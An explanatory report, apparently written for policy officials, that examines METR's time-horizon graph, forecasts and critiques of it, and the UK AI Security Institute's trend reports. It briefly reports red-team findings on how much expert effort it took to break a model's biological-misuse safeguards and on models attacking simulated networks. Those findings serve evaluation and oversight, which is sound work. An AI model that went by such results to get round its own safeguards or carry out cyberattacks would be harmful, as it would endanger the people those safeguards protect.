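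Most of these alternatives give estimates inside the published interval, which is some reassurance that the interval is realistic. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. In May 2026 it noted on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. From then until the November update, the graph could show that a model had passed 16 hours but not by how much.

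### Ajeya Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who later joined METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, because the faster recent pace might continue. Cotra gave a one-in-five chance each to a horizon under about 15 hours and one over about 40 hours.

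Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, and METR published its estimate of 12 hours on 20 February. By 5 March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had withdrawn the forecast as much too low. No measurement had refuted it, since 12 hours was still below the whole range of 15 to 40 hours, but the starting point had changed. Even with a doubling time of seven months, a time horizon of 12 hours in early February would grow to about 35 hours by the end of December. With January's doubling time of 131 days, it would reach nearly 70 hours.

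Because the interval was so wide, Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and put more weight on the underlying results. The collection had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. To go from 12 hours to 100 in that time, the horizon would have to double about every three and a half months.

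The original forecast was wrong even though its author knew the trend well and had deliberately adjusted it upwards. Much of the error came from relying mainly on a seven-year average to predict the next twelve months. An official who relied only on the long-run figure would have made a larger error.

Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will stay meaningful much longer. One person has to debug a program as a single task because each step depends on the one before, but a team can usually split up a project that would take one person a month. If most very long projects are bundles of shorter ones, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and there would be little practical difference between a horizon of two weeks and one of a year. Cotra expects this to be only partly true, because someone still has to divide the project well, which may itself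 take months.

### What the horizon does not measure

Nine months after the paper, Kwa wrote a list of clarifications for METR, having often seen people misread the graph. The first is that a time horizon measures the amount of human work, done by one person in sequence, that a model can replace with a 50% chance of success, not how long the model can work on its own. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person would. AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* gets this right in its headline, but its text wrongly describes a model that can "sustain coherent work over 14 hours".

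Another common version turns the doubling of task length into a doubling of ability. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (April 2026), a news summary, says models' "capabilities on complex software tasks are doubling every seven months". Readers will take this to mean that AI gets twice as good every seven months, but METR has no unit of overall ability that could double. Twice the horizon doesn't mean twice the usefulness either. Kwa points out that even if a model needs half as many human interventions, each one may take more work because the model fails in more complicated ways. The summary also describes the latest models as "solving 8-hour expert tasks in under two hours", although METR doesn't report how long models take.

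Some reports also get dates wrong. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot, but the original figure was seven months.

| Press wording | A correct sentence |
|---|---|
| A model that can "sustain coherent work over 14 hours" | METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time at self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours; the 95% interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. |
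| "Capabilities" are "doubling every seven months" | Between 2019 and 2025, the length of software task that the best models could complete half the time doubled about every seven months, counting length as the time a skilled person needs. |
| The original plot showed a doubling every four months | METR's first graph, in March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months since 2019; its January 2026 revision showed one about every 4.3 months for models released since 2023. |

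The correct sentences are longer, and a busy official may prefer the short ones. If there is room for only one qualification, it should probably be that the hours measure how long the tasks take humans, because getting this wrong changes what the number means.

Kwa also clarifies that a 50% horizon of five hours doesn't mean an organisation can hand a model every task shorter than five hours. Where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, a model may need to succeed at least 98% of the time to be worth using. METR can't measure a horizon at that level of reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them, and METR has about 230 tasks in all.

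The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, longer tasks aren't always harder for models. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly track the hours it takes, didn't predict whether the models would succeed, and Kwa doesn't know why. An official in a health or transport ministry therefore can't assume that METR's horizons apply to the work the ministry regulates.

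Kwa says "I really have no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR's estimate for o3 has also varied. It was 94 minutes with the original tasks and 121 in January 2026, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the conference version of the original paper, gives about 110. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than each model's uncertainty interval suggests, because models tend to struggle with the same tasks. Still, Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

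Horizons of months or years are also hard to interpret, because every task in the collection behind Kwa's comments is self-contained, while most month-long human work involves other people. A three-year horizon might mean that a model can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job without any, and METR has no tasks that could show which. Forecasts that reach so far also depend on whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kwa notes that in one published model of AI timelines, changing a single assumption about this moves the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

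Kwa still stands by the long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every six to seven months, and by its projection that models would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. That rate has held up in every reanalysis so far, but 2030 now looks too late. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. From there, models would reach 167 hours in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Even from 5.3 hours, the bottom of that model's interval, a seven-month doubling time gives the beginning of 2029.

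## The dispute over what the METR graph shows

METR's graph has shaped political arguments as well as forecasts. Fithian credits it with helping to start the campaign for slowing AI development, whose supporters include US Senator Bernie Sanders. The graph has also attracted a lot of criticism. Fox notes that one of its authors has replied that the central findings withstand the criticism. That reply holds up fairly well for the growth rate but less well for the hours on the vertical axis.

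### Contrived tasks and a handful of testers

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) concludes that the graph "cannot be saved". Witkin draws part of the case from METR's original paper, which lists ways the tasks differ from real jobs. A computer can score every task, no other people or AI agents take part, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. METR rated the tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

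That figure dates from early 2025, when the best model's horizon on the whole collection was about an hour. It shows that models do worse on messy tasks, but a low score at one date can't show whether they are improving more slowly on those tasks.

Witkin's other complaint is about the people METR timed on the tasks. For the 97 tasks that supply most of the data above one minute, Witkin counts 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. METR recruited most of these people through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks rewarded slow work.

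The bonuses make the effect of the pay less clear. Someone on $75 an hour, doing a task that took testers four hours on average, would earn about $300 in wages, plus $150 for succeeding and another $300 for being the fastest. Taking an extra hour would earn them $75 but risk the $300 speed bonus, which often required beating only two or three others. In the 2025 essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Epoch AI suspected the opposite problem, that the pay encouraged testers to guess quickly or give up early.

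The testers' unfamiliarity with the tasks matters more. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than outside testers. A company that wants to know whether a model can replace an experienced employee should therefore read METR's "five hours" as an hour or less.

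Many readers told Witkin that the growth rate would hold even if METR had measured task times badly. Witkin answered that the errors probably differ between short and long tasks. Nobody can do a one-minute task much faster than anyone else, but a specialist might finish a long one far sooner than the generalists METR hired. METR would then have overestimated how long the longest tasks take, making progress look too fast.

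The size of this effect can be calculated under assumptions that favour Witkin. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise, or one doubling every 4.6 months. If METR's times were 5 times too long for four-minute tasks and 18 times too long for 12-hour tasks, the true rise would be 50-fold, with a doubling every 6.2 months. If the times were correct for the short tasks and 18 times too long for the long ones, the doubling time would be 10.5 months.

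Witkin is right that errors in timing the tasks could change the slope, but has not shown that the errors grow with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger testers did the harder tasks. If they did, the graph would instead understate the rate of progress.

Witkin also points out that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and expects proper intervals for those times to be "enormous". When ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in the human times, the models' intervals widened by only 14%. This calculation can't correct for METR having recruited an unusual group of testers. Correcting for that would take a new group, and until METR or someone else pays for one, officials should treat the hours as a rough scale based on newcomers' working times.

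### Few long tasks, and training on similar ones

In 2025, most frontier progress was at horizons between one and four hours, but METR's original collection had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It failed every attempt at tasks of two to four hours, but there were only about six of these, mostly cybersecurity puzzles. The fitted curve had to pass between the two results, which gave METR a horizon of 59 minutes.

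Greater precision requires more tasks, because running the same tasks more often adds little information. Fithian calculates that if a model's attempts were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs would end in all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so a second attempt mostly repeats the result of the first.

METR's additions in January 2026 solved the problem only briefly. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker gave an estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and said that one task more or less could move it to 8 or 20. At January's doubling time, going from 8 to 20 hours would take nearly six months. Longer tasks are also expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks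 to do one.

Some of the progress may also come from models having seen the tasks or their solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that supply most of the data above one minute. Eleven of those 35 contained tasks with published solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public.

The drop from 12 hours to about 7 in METR's private-task check on Opus 4.6 equals roughly three months of progress at January's rate. Even if older models had gained nothing from the public tasks, the doubling time since GPT-4 would rise only from 4.6 months to just over five.

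Developers can also raise the horizon without seeing METR's tasks. Many of the longer tasks are machine-learning or cybersecurity problems, and a company that wants to sell programming agents has a strong incentive to train on similar problems. This training would raise scores on the private tasks too, so METR's check can't detect it. The models really could do more of this work, but the trend would describe the skills that developers train hardest. An official who applied it to nursing or tax inspection would probably expect change too soon.

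### Which curve?

METR's data fit an exponential closely, but other curves also fit, and some of them lead to very different forecasts. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows after an inflection point and levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 frontier models released up to November 2025 in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). The inflection point of their curve was already past, at 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

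Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for every model. The S-curve was fitted to the horizon itself, so the fit depends mostly on the latest models. A five-minute error is small for GPT-5 but longer than GPT-4's entire horizon.

New data soon contradicted the simple S-curve. A curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which this one placed in mid-2025. The best models then had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the ceiling would be three to four hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower bound, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

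Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which an AI system's time horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for "reasoning" training. They showed mathematically that a series of such technologies, each taking off as the previous one flattens, can produce roughly exponential growth until the final one flattens. When they fitted the model to METR's data, the base curve's inflection point fell in November 2024 and the reasoning curve's in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

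The forecast plateau had not appeared by November 2026, when METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in an update. But steady growth may still depend on new methods arriving in time, and officials can't tell from a straight line through past results whether another will come.

Forecasters who expected faster-than-exponential growth have made mistakes too. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, included a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In August 2025, the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. Another reader replied that the *AI 2027* curve required four hours by the end of the year. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached only about one hour.

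That same month, ryan_greenblatt (2025) lowered expectations in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. With very fast progress, the 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was just over two. ryan_greenblatt still found some acceleration, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Half a year later, Cotra had to revise a forecast upwards.

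The gap between the curves depends mainly on how far ahead one looks. In the table below, the three growing curves start from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. The last row is an illustration in which the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Curve | February 2027 | February 2028 | February 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve with its inflection in June 2025 | 3–4 hours | 3–4 hours | 3–4 hours |
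| Doubling every 7 months | 39 hours | 129 hours | 424 hours |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 83 hours | 570 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 103 hours | 2,600 hours | 1.8 million hours |

After one year the growing curves differ by less than a factor of three, which is well within the uncertainty for a single model. After three years the fastest is more than 4,000 times as high as the slowest, and it reaches infinity in September 2029. No real quantity can become infinite, so that curve has to bend at some point. This is a reason for officials to accept extrapolations of about a year, but to ask for a range of curves when someone shows them a single curve for 2030.

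Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which each step is the same size, as each degree is on the Celsius scale. Without such a scale, a higher score may show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Scores therefore can't support the claim that capability is growing exponentially, or even that a new model is a big leap.

This is a good argument against saying that AI is "twice as capable". It is weaker against METR's narrower claim, because four hours of human work is twice two hours. Fithian's reanalysis scored each model's ability from results across all tasks, without converting the scores back into hours. Once rescaled, the scores nearly matched METR's published horizons as plotted on a logarithmic axis, so the steady rise doesn't come only from METR's use of hours. But the ability scores have no natural zero, so they can't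 double, and Fithian sees no reason why difficulty should keep rising with task length in the same way for tasks longer than METR's current ones.

### Other kinds of work

In its essay, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails if models could do one-hour tasks. One answer was that METR's result came almost entirely from software tasks, and other tasks give very different horizons. A similar but speculative analysis of chess would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. But in spring 2025 the best systems completed only a little over 40% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, while people completed about 73%, typically in under two minutes.

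METR later found a gap of 40 to 100 times between software and operating a computer by sight. That is a large difference in level, but it doesn't mean that growth is confined to software. A reader who replied to Witkin recalled that some commentators had predicted it would be, and cited METR's comparison as evidence that they were probably wrong.

If two fields improve at the same rate, a gap between them amounts to a delay. A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, the trailing field is about two years behind, and at seven months it is three to four years behind. A labour ministry could plan around such a delay if someone has checked that the two rates are similar.

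A time horizon may not make sense for some work, because the calculation assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models. METR found that the two were only weakly related for questions about videos, and Fithian cites a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Models can still improve at such work, but a horizon in hours is a poor measure of that improvement. Remote work of every kind makes up only about 35% of tasks in the US economy by one measure that Epoch AI cites, and software makes up less, so evaluators shouldn't describe METR's trend as one for "jobs" or "the economy".

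### From benchmarks to the workplace

Even a software engineer's daily work doesn't look much like METR's collection of tasks. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected, that goals change, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well. Epoch AI gave a similar explanation for the unwritten emails. A model can produce a polite reply in seconds, but it may lack information such as whether its user wants the job on offer or what the two correspondents agreed last week.

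OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on the work their own staff give to AI agents. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these figures with what the METR trend implies for the same models. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

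OpenAI published its figures on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

These figures make the gap look less extreme than "133 times" does. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of around two hours, close to the 2 hours 17 minutes METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025. The 80% horizon of 12 minutes is close to the 15 minutes METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Agents in autumn 2026 did about as well on OpenAI's own research work as the best models had done on METR's tasks between one and two years earlier. The comparison is rough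 because the two sets of tasks differ, but an official may find it easier to use than a multiple.

Ten weeks earlier, in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had described the company's agents quite differently. It announced that OpenAI had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days". Both descriptions can be true, because a system may complete some well-defined tasks that take several days and still fail at more than half of the ordinary tasks that take an afternoon. An official who had heard only the September description would have greatly overestimated the system's reliability.

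One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. This objection has some merit, because Naam's long horizons are ECI scores converted into hours, not METR measurements. From May to November, METR's own tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours. Part of the gap may therefore come from the conversion.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could help explain the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which use the frontier as a whole, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare each company's models with that company's other models. Outsiders also have less evidence about Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

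The third objection is that employees sometimes assign impossible tasks. Evaluators remove such tasks from a benchmark, but they stay in a record of real work, and they have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If a tenth of tasks are impossible whatever their length, a model has to pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the simplest version of METR's curve (with β = 1), this halves the horizon. If a fifth are impossible, the model can never do better than 80%, and its horizon falls to zero. To explain the whole 33-fold gap, about 17% to 19% of the tasks would have to be impossible, depending on how steep the curve is. That seems high for work that professional researchers assign, but impossible tasks could well explain some of the gap.

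These objections account for part of the gap, but not all of it. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

METR has started to test some of the missing skills. In one of the judgement tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, even though its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

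Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A verbal grade that rises from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows the direction of change, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from it.

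### Errors in level and errors in slope

Officials usually hear the slope of METR's graph, as a doubling time, while most of the criticism is about its level, the number of hours at a given date. Overstating every horizon by the same factor c leaves the doubling time D correct, but it still moves every forecast date, by

D × log2(c)

The slope changes if the error grows, either with task length, as Witkin suspects, or over time, for instance if developers train more heavily each year on tasks like METR's. If the correct length of a task is proportional to t^γ, where t is the length METR gives it, and METR's doubling time is D, then the true doubling time is D/γ. In the earlier example, where the error rises from a factor of 5 to a factor of 18, γ is about 0.75, so the true doubling time is about a third longer.

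The next table applies these rules to one forecast, the date when models reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours). It starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and uses January's doubling time of 4.3 months.

| Assumption | True doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's figures are correct | 4.3 months | June 2027 |
| All human times are 5 times too long | 4.3 months | April 2028 |
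| The error rises from 5 times for four-minute tasks to 18 times for 12-hour tasks | 5.7 months | November 2029 |
| The work has horizons 40 times shorter, growing at the same rate | 4.3 months | May 2029 |
| The work has horizons 40 times shorter, growing more slowly | 7 months | Mid-2031 |

Correcting an error in the starting value alone can thus delay a forecast date by almost two years without changing the doubling time. Small errors hardly matter for planning, but a 40-fold error does. An official who hears a doubling time should also ask for the starting value for the kind of work in question.

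Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continued, workplace performance would fall further behind the benchmark each year, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast would not correct it. But four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend. OpenAI also said in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks, which can hold down the success rate even as a system improves.

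A longer record would help settle the matter if the mix of tasks stays comparable. An internal horizon of 12 minutes would grow to about 83 minutes after a year if it doubled every 4.3 months, and to about 39 minutes if it doubled every seven months.

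## The UK AI Security Institute's trend reports

METR and Epoch AI publish their trends for anyone to use, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works inside the government it informs, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, and for two years it shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It began publishing trends in December 2025. By April 2026, ministers were citing a doubling time in warnings to businesses that AISI had not yet published. AISI published a different estimate a month later.

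### More than 30 models, none of them named

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests of more than 30 models but does not label individual models. AISI says it wanted to show general trends rather than compare models or developers. Another reason is probably that companies give AISI access to their models voluntarily, sometimes before release, and a public ranking might make them less willing to do so.

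Pooling results across companies suits readers who make policy for the whole industry, but outsiders can't check the trend because they can't match a point on the charts to a model and rerun the test. Nor can they see whether one company produced most of the gains. AISI also keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret.

Many of the charts show the best score so far as a line that steps up whenever a new model sets a record. For biology and chemistry questions, AISI plots scores relative to those of human experts, so officials can read the approximate date when models overtook experts directly from the chart. But a best-so-far line can never fall, so it doesn't show when a newer model does worse than an earlier one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

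| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Cyber tasks that typically need ten years' experience | No model completed one before 2025 | First completed in 2025 |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour by mid-2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
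| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts in 2022 | Passed experts in early 2024, up to 60% above them in 2025 |
| Advice on laboratory experiments that go wrong | Below experts until mid-2024 | Almost 90% above experts in 2025 |
| The same kind of advice, based on images | Below experts until 2025 | Passed experts in mid-2025 |

AISI's biology percentages are easy to misread because they are relative to low expert scores. People with doctorates or similar experience scored only 38% on the biology questions, which AISI made difficult on purpose, so a score 60% above theirs is about 61%, not 98%. Similarly, a score "almost 90%" above the experts' 44% on biology troubleshooting is in the low 80s.

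Passing a human baseline also means only that models scored higher than the experts on that test. The same generation of models could find DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish. AISI does have some evidence beyond test scores. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

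The cyber levels have no measured baseline of this kind. AISI sorts tasks by how much experience a person would need, but one of its summaries gives an apprentice less than a year of experience, while its glossary gives one to three years. The top level may also contain few tasks. Eight of the 70 tasks in a set that AISI described in July 2026 were at expert level, so "the first expert-level task" can mean one success among very few tasks.

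### What "upper bound" means

The report puts the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks at roughly eight months, "as an estimated upper bound". This means that task length was estimated to double every eight months or faster, which is growth of at least 2.8-fold a year. Officials could easily misread "upper bound" as the most alarming case and so plan for the slowest growth consistent with the estimate.

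Two limitations described in the appendix help explain why the true figure could be shorter. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested later and presumably better versions but plotted them at the original release date. That raises the early points and flattens the line. AISI also often gave models less computing power and worse tools than it could have. If this held back newer models more than older ones, it would flatten the line further.

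Readers can't check the eight-month doubling time from the text, which gives only "under ten minutes" and "over an hour". Growth from ten minutes to an hour in about 29 months would mean a doubling every 11 months. Doubling every eight months would require roughly twelvefold growth over the same period, for example from five minutes to an hour. The figures in the text are compatible with either rate, and AISI could have let readers check by printing the two estimates.

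AISI worded its claims about the future carefully. The report says it "should not be read as a forecast", and the accompanying summary, *5 key findings*, adds that the trends may not continue but that people must take seriously the possibility that they will. Officials can act on that advice without assuming that anyone can predict what 2028 will look like.

### The press release and the factsheet

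The UK government issued two shorter documents on 18 December 2025. The first, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is a press release that repeats the main figures but changes several of them slightly.

| AISI's report | Press release |
|---|---|
| The length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time doubles roughly every eight months, as an upper bound | The duration of "some cyber tasks" is roughly doubling every eight months |
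| Expert-level cyber tasks typically need more than ten years' experience | An expert-level task needs "up to 10 years" |
| Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort for one model as for another released six months earlier | The time to get round a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold "between model generations" |
| AISI may be underestimating what models can do | Left out |
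| The report is not a forecast | Kept |
| Results in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world | Kept |

The government mostly kept the caveats that make the findings less worrying and dropped those that make them more worrying. Readers learn that the tests are artificial and predict nothing, but not that the eight-month figure might really be six months or that the models might be better than their scores. The safeguards result also looks more reassuring without AISI's finding that there was much less progress outside biological misuse. Omitting the 50% success level had the opposite effect, making the claim about cyber tasks sound stronger than it is.

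This may just be the result of shortening a technical report, but the press office had access to the people who could have caught it. The release quotes Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, calling the report the "most robust public evidence from a government body so far" on the speed of progress.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains why the government published the report and says that the findings will inform policy decisions and work with AI developers. It also lists what the government is doing about AI risks, including preparing for "rapid transformative impacts". It gives no test results or doubling time and states no limitations. An official with five minutes would naturally choose the factsheet, but would learn only that trends exist, not what they are. Adding one line with the eight-month figure, the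 words "or less" and the 50% success level would have fixed that.

### From eight months to 4.7

In February 2026, within about three months of making the eight-month estimate, AISI estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It first made this estimate public in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Task length grows 2.8-fold in one year and 23-fold in three if it doubles every eight months, compared with nearly sixfold and about 200-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

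AISI uses METR's time-horizon method on its own "narrow" cyber tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The post focuses on the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon used in December. This choice may have little effect on the slope, because AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months at both success levels.

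AISI also stated in full what one of its horizons means, which few evaluators do. It estimates that in its own test setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed in 80% of its attempts at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided that the tasks "are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". Each of these conditions changes the number or limits where it applies. In December, the public had read that models could complete cyber tasks of over an hour. Someone who saw only "16 minutes" in May might have thought that AI had got worse, when the main differences were the success level and the model, since Sonnet 4.5 was not at the frontier for cyber tasks.

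AISI calls the drop in doubling time from eight months to 4.7 an acceleration, but some of the drop may come from the choice of starting date. The chart behind the eight-month figure starts in early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. METR's doubling time also got shorter when METR left out older models, without any new data. A fair test would compare the two periods using the same tasks and the same success level, and AISI has not published one. Progress probably did accelerate, since Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration around the same time in three of its four measures, but the size of the change is less certain.

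AISI checked whether one unusual model was producing the trend by removing each model in turn and refitting the line. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is reassuring. However, a briefing shouldn't present this range as a confidence interval, because it reflects only changes in the set of models, while the tasks and human times stay the same in every run. Even this range implies growth of between about 150-fold and 440-fold over a three-year rulemaking.

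The tasks are the weaker part. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six. All the long horizons are too high if those six happen to be easy for AI, and too low if they happen to be hard.

By the time AISI published, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, had done far better than either trend implied. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit. The tasks were now saturated, so AISI could tell that the two models were above the trend line, but not how far above. It said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it didn't fit a new doubling time to them. That was the right decision, because two models released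 within weeks of each other provide almost no evidence about a slope.

Mythos Preview was also hard to place on a trend plotted against release dates, because it improved without getting a new name. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covered one version in April, and AISI then received a newer one. The newer version completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. It was the first model to complete the harder range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

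AISI checked its result against METR's data on software tasks. At the 80% level, the METR data gave a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or four months with Mythos Preview included. The agreement is good evidence that the fast pace isn't specific to AISI's tasks. It is weaker evidence about the real world, because the two organisations test many of the same models by the same method, and software and cyber skills overlap.

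AISI ends by saying that its evidence doesn't show "how the pace of progress will evolve", when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well models would do against "defended, real-world systems". The second limit is awkward for officials, who often want a date. They can compute one from the doubling time, but only by assuming that the doubling time will hold, which AISI declined to do.

### The limit of 2.5 million tokens

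Models read, write and reason in tokens, which are words or parts of words. AISI stops each attempt at a narrow cyber task after 2.5 million tokens and counts an unfinished attempt as a failure, even if the model would have succeeded with more.

The limit gives every model the same budget, so a new model can't look better just because AISI spent more on testing it. It also keeps the horizon measurable, because without the limit the best models succeed so often that AISI can't find the task length at which their success rate drops to 80%.

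The 2.5-million-token limit makes the results understate what models can do by a large margin. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens in its July 2026 study, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly two hours to 14. An attacker could also use more than 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85.

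A fixed token limit cuts off long tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises almost in proportion to the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work would take billions. The Last Ones, the easier of the two cyber ranges AISI had in May, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

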